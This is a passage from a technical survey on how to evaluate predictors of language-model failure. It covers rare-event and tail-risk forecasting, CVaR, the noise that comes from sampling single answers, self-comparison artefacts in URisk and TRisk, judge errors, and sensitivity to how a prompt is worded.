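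Estimating a small rate is harder still. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) estimates that an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples. Even then, only about ten of the samples would contain the event, so the standard error would be about a third of the estimate. Searching directly for failures finds them faster, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure doesn't provide an estimate of its probability.

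### Forecasting the worst prompt

A right-or-wrong outcome gives very little information about a prompt that fails once in 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each test prompt's probability of producing an unwanted output. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones grow predictably with the number of prompts, so one can forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

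Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold step, it will be 2.25 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%, which is twenty times the highest value in the test.

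To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, this plot is nearly straight at high scores for many distributions. They therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They compare this method with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, which produces forecasts that depend largely on ordinary prompts.

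The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test prompts and were compared with the results on larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Mean error of the tail line | Mean error of the normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability on any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
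| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail line's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

A mean error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. If it covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the mean error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. But a developer who relies on a single forecast can't tell in advance whether it is badly wrong.

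Most of the tests used the probability of one exact output, which Jones and colleagues could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling. That leaves out every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 outputs per prompt and counted any that contained a key term. The mean error was only 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. (Repeated sampling can also uncover failures that a single answer hides, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) is about choosing the prompts that deserve it.)

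*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst prompt, but it estimates each prompt's probability of failure by importance sampling. This method samples the outputs of interest more often, then corrects for the oversampling. If a share F of prompts have a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. When F is 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 prompts.

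### Errors that cost more

A wrong drug dose is a far more serious failure than a wrong date in a trivia answer. The usual way to account for this is to multiply the probability of each failure by its severity. Suppose a wrong answer to P2 has a severity of 100 and a wrong answer to any other prompt has a severity of 1. The model gets P2 wrong 10% of the time, so P2's expected severity is 10, compared with 0.95 for P8. P2 should therefore be first in the reviewer's queue, but a perfect failure predictor would place it seventh because it ranks prompts only by their probability of failure.

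Some models make severe errors often enough for researchers to count them. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used a language model to grade the severity of errors made by open-weight models. The expected number of errors graded catastrophic ranged from about 3,000 per million queries for the best models to 53,000–63,000 for two small ones. These figures depend on which errors the grading model labeled catastrophic, and users might label them differently.

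A predictor can also forecast harm directly. In *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2026) try to predict from a health query alone whether a search engine will return pages that are on topic but medically wrong. They measure harm by how closely the engine's ranking resembles one with the most harmful pages at the top. This harm score can be high even when ordinary search quality is high, because a harmful page still counts as relevant.

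One study compared standard predictors of search quality with GPT-4o's ratings of each query, from 1 to 5, for qualities such as ambiguity and controversy. On one set of health queries, with BM25 as the search method, the ambiguity rating had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with harm, compared with 0.21 for the best standard predictor. On another set, a standard predictor based on word statistics did better, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.31 for the best GPT-4o rating. More than half of the relevant pages in that set counted as harmful, so predicting relevance also partly predicted harm.

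Carrera and colleagues also found that the predictions were steadier for the most harmful queries than for the harmless ones, which they consider encouraging for safety. But they scored the predictors only by correlation, which doesn't show how many of the most harmful queries a warning system would miss. The CVaR of the harm that remains after the warnings would be closer to what users experience.

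### How few cases there are in the tail

The main objection to all these measures is that they depend on very few observations. On the eight prompts, A's CVaR of 0.3125 is due to P8. A test set without P8 would have reversed the verdict, since A's order would be perfect and its CVaR would be 0, while B's CVaR would be 0.143 because the errors would be divided by seven.

Larger tests have the same problem. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer to 1% of prompts, with a loss of 1, and all other answers have a loss of 0. The true CVaR over the worst 5% is 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. An evaluator with 200 test prompts estimates it by averaging the ten highest losses. The test has a 13% chance of containing no harmful answers, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 5% chance of containing five or more, which gives an estimate of at least 0.50. One more harmful answer raises the mean loss by 0.005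 but raises the CVaR estimate by 0.10.

Published results show the same difficulty. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) needed 10,000 samples to control CVaR over the worst 10% of losses in a credit-scoring task because most losses were zero. Even then, the bounds were wide. *ERRORQUAKE* gives its sample size as both 4,000 and 10,000 queries, so a rate of 3,000 catastrophic errors per million corresponds to either 12 or 30 answers. With 12 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 1,700 to 5,200 per million. That interval is narrow enough to separate the best models from the two small ones, but not from a model with a measured rate of 4,000.

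An average over the same 200 prompts includes no more severe failures, so reporting only the average makes the uncertainty look small without reducing it. An upper bound is more honest. If none of the 200 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be 1.5%. The CVaR over the worst 5% would then be 0.30, and an evaluator can report that figure instead of zero.

Measuring a probability for each prompt, as Jones and colleagues do, gets more information from the same prompts, but the forecast depends on the tail continuing in a straight line. *ERRORQUAKE* warns that the curves it fits to error severity are not reliable for extrapolation. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for prompt sets up to about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, because generating the millions of prompts needed to test larger forecasts would have cost too much. They also drew the evaluation prompts and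 the later prompts from the same source, but real users may change what they ask once they learn what a model will do.

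## One prompt, many outcomes

A language model usually samples its words at random, so it may answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If an evaluator records only one answer to P6, which the model gets right half the time, the label of success or failure will depend on luck. By contrast, a search engine's ranking function usually returns the same list each time it gets the same query, so one run is enough to measure how well it serves that query.

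The prompt's success rate is a steadier target, though it also depends on the rest of the setup. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* estimates the failure probability, which is one minus the success rate, as the share of failures among repeated answers with the model, prompt and temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) held fixed. The success rate also depends on how the system combines its answers. If it takes a majority vote of five, P3's success rate rises from 0.80 to 0.94 and P7's falls from 0.30 to 0.16. The evaluator should measure the rate for the procedure users will get.

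A predictor that sees only the prompt can't do better than forecast this rate. The limits derived next don't apply to a predictor that also reads the answer, because it can sometimes spot the mistake.

### What a single answer does to each score

Let s be a prompt's success rate, m the mean of s over all prompts, and y the label from one answer (1 if correct, 0 if not). On each prompt, y equals s on average. If a predictor's score f was fixed before the model answered, f therefore has the same covariance with y as with s. The variance of y is m(1 − m), as for any yes-or-no outcome. It follows that

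correlation of f with y = (correlation of f with s) × SD(s) / √(m(1 − m))

A perfect predictor has a correlation of 1 with s, so its correlation with the labels is SD(s) / √(m(1 − m)), and no other predictor can be expected to exceed that. For the eight success rates, the standard deviation is 0.288 and m is 0.60, which gives a ceiling of 0.288/0.490, or 0.59. (This is the value for a large test in which prompts with these eight rates are equally common. On eight answers, the result would vary a great deal.)

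More answers per prompt raise the ceiling. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of the labels into two parts, one from differences between questions and one from differences between answers to the same question:

m(1 − m) = Var(s) + mean of s(1 − s)

Here that is 0.240 = 0.083 + 0.157. Averaging k answers to each prompt divides the second part by k, so the ceiling becomes

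√( Var(s) / (Var(s) + mean of s(1 − s) / k) )

It is 0.85 with five answers per prompt, 0.92 with ten and 0.99 with a hundred.

The other scores also change when the labels come from single answers:

| Score | Perfect predictor | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, true success rates | 1 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Pearson, ten answers per prompt | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Pearson, one answer | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
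| Kendall's tau, true success rates | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Kendall's tau, one answer | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| AUROC, one answer | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Brier score, one answer | 0.157 | 0.178 | 0.225 |

The values for tau are averages over the possible results on the eight prompts, with tied pairs counted as neither concordant nor discordant. Tau falls for every predictor, but A and B no longer have the same tau. When each prompt has a single answer, a reversed pair lowers tau, on average, in proportion to the gap between the two prompts' success rates. A reverses P4 and P8, whose success rates differ by 0.65, while the largest difference in any pair that B reverses is 0.25.

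The Brier scores are the same as before, because they were already based on one fresh answer to each prompt. Single answers make the score noisier but don't change its average. Expected calibration error is biased upwards, since a bin with one prompt and a 60% forecast will be off by 0.4 or 0.6 whatever the model answers.

### Weak predictors and unpredictable outcomes

A correlation of 0.35 could mean that the predictor is poor or that nobody could have predicted the labels. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) separates the two by calculating the share of the predictable variation that a predictor captures. This share is the squared correlation divided by the reliability of the labels, which is the square of the ceiling. With single answers, predictor A captures 35% and predictor B captures 76%.

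Nobody needs to know the true success rates to do this. An evaluator can run the whole test twice and correlate the two sets of labels. That correlation estimates the reliability R of one run (0.35 here), and its square root is the ceiling. *SCRIBE* (2026), which applies the method to human ratings, gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of k runs:

R with k runs = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

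The ceiling is even lower if the predictor's own scores vary between runs, as they do when a model's forecast of its success is sampled. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates this ceiling as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

Duan used the ceiling to study which mathematics problems a model would get better at after further training. The study covered 18 separately trained versions of two small models and up to 1,532 competition problems, with at least 64 answers to each problem from every model. The noise came mostly from differences between training runs. Among rarely solved problems, much the same ones improved in runs by different groups, and the ceiling was about 0.9. The two best signals available before training had correlations of 0.52 and 0.45 with the improvement, so they explained only 30% and 24% of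 the predictable variation.

The method fails if the two sets of labels share an error. Duan first measured every improvement against the same estimate of the original model's pass rate, so any mistake in that estimate made the runs look more alike. With separate estimates, the ceilings fell from 0.89 to 0.80 for one model and from 0.90 to 0.84 for the other. *Measured or Real?* (2026) warns about the same problem for scores computed from one training run. It also reports that, in an image classification case, the classical correction of correlations for unreliable measurements gave impossible values above 1 in 70 of 100 classes.

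### A model compared with itself

URisk counts losses on single prompts, so random differences between answers affect it more than they affect an average. Suppose an evaluator runs the current model twice, calls the first run the baseline and the second the new system, and marks each answer right or wrong. On a prompt with success rate p, the second run shows a loss if the baseline is right and the rerun is wrong, which has probability p(1 − p). A gain has the same probability. Over all prompts, the mean gain and mean loss are therefore both equal to the mean of p(1 − p), and

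URisk = G − (1 + α)L = −α × mean of p(1 − p)

For the eight prompts, this is −0.157α, or −0.78 at α = 5. A negative URisk is supposed to mean that the evaluator should keep the baseline, but here the new system and the baseline are the same system.

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this false penalty, but more slowly than it raises the ceiling on correlation:

| Answers per prompt, each run | Ceiling on correlation | Self-comparison URisk, α = 1 | Self-comparison URisk, α = 5 |
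|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | −0.157 | −0.78 |
| 5 | 0.85 | −0.088 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.065 | −0.33 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.021 | −0.11 |

For large k, the penalty falls with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

TRisk doesn't protect against the error. In the self-comparison with single answers, each prompt contributes 1 with probability p(1 − p), −(1 + α) with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. If v is the mean of p(1 − p), the variance of these contributions is v(1 + (1 + α)²) − α²v². At α = 5 the standard deviation is 2.28, so with c prompts

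TRisk ≈ −0.784 / (2.28/√c) = −0.344√c

When a model is compared with itself, TRisk would typically pass −2 at 34 prompts. It would be about −2.4 with the 50 queries of a TREC track, making the model look significantly riskier than the identical baseline, and about −11 with 1,000 prompts. At α = 1, it would take 124 prompts to pass −2. The test correctly detects that the average contribution is below zero, but when outcomes are noisy, an average of zero no longer means that the two systems are equally good.

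The penalty can also make a better model look worse. Model Y is at least as good as the current model on every prompt and has a URisk of 0.10 at every α. But with one answer from each model, Y's expected URisk is −0.01 at α = 1 and −0.47 at α = 5.

### How much current models vary

The eight success rates are invented, but at least one recent system varies about as much. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use a chemistry simulator to answer 200 multiple-choice questions, reports four runs of an agent built on GPT-5.1. The agent was always right on 42 questions, always wrong on 40, and inconsistent between runs on the other 118. The paper's counts imply a mean p(1 − p) of 0.16 and a correlation ceiling of 0.59, the same as in the example. Compared with itself, this agent would have a URisk of about −0.81 at α = 5.

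Stable averages are no evidence against such changes. If a model's success rates across a test matched those on the eight prompts, two runs would disagree on 31% of prompts. On a test of 1,000 prompts, though, overall accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points, because most of the changes would cancel out. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that almost 90% of its benchmark scores varied by less than one point across three runs. We can't tell from this figure how many individual answers changed.

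In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models that operate particle physics software, ten locally run models attempted 28 tasks five times each. The standard deviation of a model's average score was about 0.013, but in 49 of the 280 model-task pairs, the model passed on some runs and failed on others.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, doesn't remove all the variation. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models this way on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics questions, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. If 2% change, half in each direction, comparing a model with itself gives a URisk of −0.05 at α = 5, and TRisk falls below −2 at about 600 prompts. Testing at zero temperature also measures only one way of using the model, which may not be how users encounter it.

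The newest models still give different answers to the same open-ended prompt. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models summarise the themes in customer feedback and scored how much the themes changed between runs, with 0 for no change. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.706. These scores don't measure success rates, since a different set of themes isn't necessarily a worse one.

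### Why a few passes prove little

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, treat each test as a coin toss with an unknown chance θ of success. After a passes and b failures, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | results) ∝ P(θ) × θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ

The result depends on P(θ), the distribution of success rates before any test. P(θ) was estimated using 70 tasks. A language model wrote ten ordinary programs and ten prompts for each task, and every program and prompt was run on about 100 instances of its task. Most of the 700 ordinary programs were either always right or always wrong, so three passes are strong evidence that such a program works. Many of the 700 prompts were right most of the time but not always, and these often pass three tests too.

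The same arithmetic applies here to the success rate over repeated answers to one fixed input, although their θ is the success rate of one instruction over many inputs. Suppose an evaluator picks one of the eight prompts at random and gets three correct answers out of three. The next answer then has an 83% chance of being correct, and there is a 44% chance that the model gets this prompt wrong at least one time in five.

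To get better estimates from few tests, Zheng and colleagues built P(θ) from the results of similar prompts on similar tasks. On 60 prompts for exam questions, coding and simulated household tasks, this predicted later performance better than assuming all success rates were equally likely. The advantage was smaller for GPT-5-mini than for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-5-mini's success rates were closer to 0% or 100%. Labels based on a single answer may therefore become more reliable as models improve on a given kind of task, although outcomes vary again on harder tasks, as they did for the GPT-5.1 agent.

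### Failures that five answers miss

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* measured how many failing prompts are missed when a model answers each prompt only a few times. The study used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark on which a failure is usually a harmful answer. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered each prompt five times, then another 150 times in a separate run.

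| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that failed, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of answers that failed, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| No failure in 5, but at least one in 150 | 790 | 214 |

Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed about half of the failing prompts for Qwen and almost three quarters for Gemma.

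Whether a prompt gets the label "ever fails" depends on how many answers the evaluator samples. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of failing at least once in five answers and a 78% chance in 150. A predictor's AUROC on this label can therefore change just because the evaluator sampled more answers. The failure rate doesn't depend on the number of answers, though the estimate of it does.

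The study then trained a set of decision trees to predict, from features of a prompt's text, which of the apparently safe prompts would fail in the longer run. The training data were the five-answer results on other prompts. Of the tenth of Qwen's prompts ranked as riskiest, 40.8% failed at least once, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts, a ratio of 2.54. The ratio for Gemma was 1.87. Simply ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well, with ratios of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma. Single labels can therefore be good enough to train a predictor even when they are too noisy to judge one prompt, because the noise averages out over many similar prompts.

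It is less clear that training on success rates works better than training on single labels. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe trained on the success rate of repeated attempts outscored one trained on final labels. But nobody had recorded the second probe's training data, so the difference in scores may not be due to the type of label. A simple rule based on length also beat both probes in every run.

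### Reruns as a control

An evaluator can find out how much of a negative URisk is noise by running the baseline again and scoring the rerun as if it were a new system. If the replacement scores no worse than the rerun, its negative URisk is no evidence that it is riskier.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used a control of this kind to study how meaningless text before a question affects a model's answers. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the text and 20 with it, then measured the average drop in success rate over the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Chance alone would make this drop positive, so they drew fake "before" and "after" samples from the answers without the text, measured the drop between those, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5, the extra text changed average accuracy by at most 0.9 points on any of four test sets. After the subtraction,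 the drop over the worst tenth was still between 4.3 and 12.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues caution that subtracting the noise doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the effect. The eight prompts show how large the remaining error can be. The table gives the expected URisk at α = 5, with the current model as the baseline:

| New system | True success rates | One answer each | Minus the rerun's score | Separate answers |
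|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the current model | 0 | −0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Model X | −0.275 | −0.63 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| Model Y | 0.10 | −0.47 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

Subtracting the rerun's score makes model X look safe, although it usually fails on P3. The rerun has the most false losses on prompts with middling success rates. X succeeds more often than the current model on most of those prompts, so it has fewer false losses there, and the subtraction removes too much.

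The last column adapts another of Zhang and colleagues' checks, in which they used some answers to find the worst-affected questions and different ones to measure the drop. For URisk, each system answers every prompt twice. The first pair of answers decides whether the prompt counts as a loss, and the second pair gives the size of the difference:

(1/c) Σ (r₂ − b₂) × (1 + α if r₁ < b₁, otherwise 1)

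If nothing has changed, r₂ − b₂ averages zero on every prompt regardless of the first pair's result, so the expected score is zero. For X and Y, the expected scores have the right sign but the wrong size. One pair of answers shows X's loss on P3 only 64% of the time and sometimes falsely indicates a loss on prompts where X is better. More answers would bring the result closer to the true URisk.

### Where to spend the answers

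An evaluator who can collect only a fixed number of answers has to choose between more prompts and more answers per prompt. More prompts are better for estimating an average, if suitable ones are available, because they reduce both parts of the variance. Detecting a loss on a single prompt requires repeated answers. Five answers from each model are about enough to detect X's loss on P3, from 0.80 to 0.20, but detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 takes about 150 from each.

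When the set of prompts is fixed, repeated answers often make average scores more precise too. Wang compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that random differences between answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who treats two models' results as unrelated can reliably distinguish them only if their scores differ by about 11 points. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

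Scores should also come with intervals that cover the noise from both the sampled answers and the choice of prompts. Wang criticises evaluations whose error bars come only from reruns on the same questions, because they ignore the chance involved in which questions the test contains. Resampling whole prompts, with each prompt's answers kept together, accounts for both. No interval corrects the self-comparison error, though, and with enough prompts the evaluator would get a narrow interval around −0.78.

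### When the judge is wrong

All of this assumes that the answers are marked correctly. For free-form text, the marker is usually either a formula that compares the answer with a reference or another language model acting as judge. If a judge makes random mistakes on 5% of answers, the correlation ceiling for the eight prompts falls from 0.59 to 0.53 and the mean loss in a self-comparison rises from 0.157 to 0.175.

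Random mistakes at least treat all predictors alike. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive their effect on AUROC. Let u be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and w the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + w − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5)

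With u and w both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Every predictor's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of predictors stays the same as long as u + w is above 1.

The ranking of predictors can change if the judge's mistakes and a predictor's scores have a common cause. Answer length is the best-documented example. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group is correct. One predictor always trusts short answers more, so its true AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. Another flags 60% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones, regardless of length, so its true AUROC is 0.60. The judge marks 20 correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes.

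| Predictor | No mistakes | 20 mistakes at random | 20 mistakes, all on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts short answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ignores length | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the last column, the judge marks 50 of the 100 short answers and 30 of the 100 long ones as correct. This makes short answers look better than long ones, and the useless predictor gets the better score. Collecting more answers would make this result more precise, but it would still be wrong.

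Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real evaluations. They scored eight predictors with seven ways of marking answers, on four models and four question sets. Some common predictors, such as the probability of the whole answer, depend on length. That probability is a product of word probabilities, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. Some marking formulas also favour short answers, because they measure how much of the answer overlaps with a short reference. Length alone was a competitive predictor under most of those formulas, but it came last when language models judged the answers.

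Santilli and colleagues also had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the language model judges agreed with those marks best. So they recommend such judges, provided that somebody checks them against human marks on each new task. They warn against using one model as both judge and predictor, because it may miss the same mistakes in both roles. Their predictors mostly worked from finished answers, but a judge's bias can also inflate the score of a predictor that is given only the prompt. If the judge marks down long answers, and the predictor has learned which prompts lead to them, it will appear to predict failure.

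A small set of human marks can correct an overall failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that estimates how often the judge catches real failures and how often it raises false alarms, then adjusts the acceptable failure rate to match:

limit on the judged rate = false alarm rate + (catch rate − false alarm rate) × limit on the true rate

If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, a limit of 10% on real failures becomes a limit of 13.5% on judged ones. This adjustment doesn't identify which prompts the judge mislabelled, so it can't correct a correlation or a URisk.

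False alarms matter most when an evaluator is looking for prompts that ever fail. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that never fails still has a 14% chance of being flagged at least once in 150 answers. That is close to the 16% of Qwen's apparently safe prompts that failed in the longer AIRBench run. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in that run, and one of the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts. The researcher agreed with 80% of them, rejected 17 of the 90 flagged failures, and found 23 failures among the 110 answers the judge had passed. These error rates may not apply to the full data, because the judge had flagged 45% of the checked answers, far more than in the experiment as a whole. Some of the hidden failures are probably false alarms, and a person would have to read the flagged answers to find out how many.

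## When the prompt is not what fails

Every score so far gives each prompt one value, either a label or a success rate. This works if difficulty is a property of the prompt and the model succeeds or fails on it once. But rewording a prompt slightly can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and an agent may take fifty steps before anything goes wrong.

### The same question in other words

A test set usually contains one wording of each question, and evaluators assume that it can stand for the others. PromptSET can be used to check this assumption because it records the outcome for ten wordings of each question. Razavi and colleagues plot the results as a histogram and give no single figure for how often rewording changes the outcome. When the model got the original right, it tended to get many of the rephrasings right too, but after a wrong answer to the original, most often only one of the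 ten wordings worked. The histogram starts at one correct wording, so it seems to leave out questions the model never got right. Those are probably common on HotpotQA, where the model answered about 11% of prompts correctly.

Some of these changes may not be the model's fault. One rephrasing in the manuscript on *VAP3* turns "Which Monkee was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington DC?" into the vaguer "Who is the Monkee with a connection to the nation's capital?" An example from Razavi and colleagues first asks for the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and then for the "geographical location". The model answered the second version with "Sudan's confluence", which counts as wrong because it isn't Khartoum, even though that version no longer asks for a city.

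In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) controlled for this more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rephrasings, and automatic checks discarded any that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% of them asked the same thing. The study covered 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions, with sampling switched off. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But on up to 23% of questions, the label for the original wording differed from the most common label across all wordings, and up to 47% of questions had more than one label.

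On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3% on the original wordings and 52.7% by majority vote over all wordings, but the two methods gave different labels to 16.5% of the questions. By comparison, in the school mathematics experiment described earlier, rerunning models on identical prompts at zero temperature changed about 2% of outcomes.

The highest rates overstate how often success turns into failure, though. Answers to the factual questions were labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of SimpleQA's questions right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so correctness can have changed on at most 15.9% of them. At least 5.9 points of the reported 21.8% mismatch must therefore be changes between a wrong answer and no answer.

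The fall in average accuracy is also hard to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wordings and 89.7% averaged over all wordings. If 2–8% of the rephrasings slightly change the question, they could account for a good part of that gap. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports larger falls of 6 to 10 points for two models with 7 billion parameters on school science questions.

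One measure of sensitivity to wording, described in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), is the average difference in correctness between two wordings of a question. If the model gets k of n wordings right, it equals

S = 2k(n − k) / (n(n − 1))

With ten wordings, S is 0.20 when the model gets nine right and 0.56 when it gets five right. But S also rises when the model's answers vary at random. If wording had no effect on the eight prompts of the running example, the average S with one sampled answer per wording would still be 0.31, because that is how often two answers to the same prompt disagree. To measure the effect of wording, a study must collect several answers to each wording or switch sampling off, as Faghih and colleagues did.

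They also report the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, which they treat as its reliable knowledge, and the share it answers correctly in at least one wording, which they treat as its latent knowledge. Both shares depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering correctly on each of ten wordings, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time. If the chance is 30%, it gets at least one right 97% of the time, so one correct answer would be weak evidence of latent knowledge.

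#### Scoring the group

When a test contains several wordings of each question, an evaluator should score the question and the wording separately. The question score compares the predictor's average over a question's wordings with the model's average success on them. The wording score uses only pairs of prompts that share a question, and checks whether the predictor rates the wording that worked as more likely to succeed. An ordinary AUROC over PromptSET's test prompts would measure almost nothing about wording, since only about one pair in 3,800 comes from the same question. A team that wants to rewrite prompts, or choose among the query variants discussed earlier, needs the wording score.

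Related wordings also make a test look larger than it is. If the labels of two wordings of the same question have a correlation ρ, then N prompts in groups of m give an average about as precisely as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated prompts would. PromptSET has 3,441 test questions and so 34,410 test prompts. With a correlation of 0.35, they are worth about 8,300. Resampling whole questions gives an error margin that takes this into account.

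All the wordings of a question must also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. PromptSET ensures this by splitting the questions before generating the rephrasings. If a random 70% of all wordings had gone into the training data instead, only about one test wording in 50,000 would have had no other wording of its question there. Suppose the eight success rates in the running example were the shares of wordings that a model gets right. A predictor that had memorised those shares would score an AUROC of 0.84 on further wordings of the same eight questions, even though it had learned nothing it could use on other questions.

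### The same prompt on another model

Companies often replace their models and would like to keep the same failure predictor, but that is safe only if the new model fails on the same prompts as the old one. Poesina's text-to-image benchmark gave an early reason to doubt that it does. The benchmark uses the same 10,200 texts as prompts for two image generators and as queries for two image search models, with more than 1.6 million human relevance judgments. The correlation between how hard a text was for the generators and how hard it was for the search models was very low. However, this compares two different tasks, and two language models that answer the same questions have much more in common.

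In PromptSET, Razavi and colleagues asked LLaMA 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, two small models from 2024, which prompts they could answer. The results appear to score each model's forecasts against both models' answers, because each forecaster labels the same share of TriviaQA prompts answerable in both halves of the results (97% for LLaMA and 74% for Mistral). If so, the published precision and recall imply that LLaMA labelled about 98% of the successes and 96% of the failures answerable, whichever model's answers are used, while Mistral labelled about 77% and 72%. Neither model predicted its own results noticeably better than the other's, but only because the forecasts contain so little information about either model.

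The more informative a predictor is, the larger the advantage over guessing it can lose when the model's settings change. The linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B lost half of its advantage when only the reasoning effort changed.

No single figure can describe how well a predictor transfers to another model, as the eight prompts illustrate. Suppose a predictor gives the current model's exact success rates and is applied to X and Y, the two possible replacements from the comparison of baselines. The prompts have the same order by success rate for Y as for the current model, so the predictor's Kendall's tau on Y is 1. On X it is only 0.54, because X usually fails on P3, which the predictor places third. Even on Y, the predicted probabilities average 60% while the model succeeds 70% of the time, so a system with a fixed threshold would refuse too many prompts.

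The unit to score here is a prompt paired with a model. A claim that a predictor transfers to new models should be tested on models that weren't used to train it, with a separate result for each. The old model's success rates are a good baseline. If a new method can't rank the new model's failures better than this baseline, it has probably learned which questions are hard in general.

### Which stage failed

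Many systems search for documents, write an answer from them and then have another language model grade it. A bad result can come from any of these stages. *Failing Forward*, a manuscript from 2026, asks whether the same queries cause trouble in all three. It uses four years of queries from TREC's Deep Learning track and defines a hard query separately for each stage:

- for retrieval, the quarter of queries with the lowest NDCG@10;
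- for generation, the quarter whose answers have the lowest BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to passages that people marked as relevant;
- for judging, the quarter on which a language model's relevance labels disagree most often with human ones.

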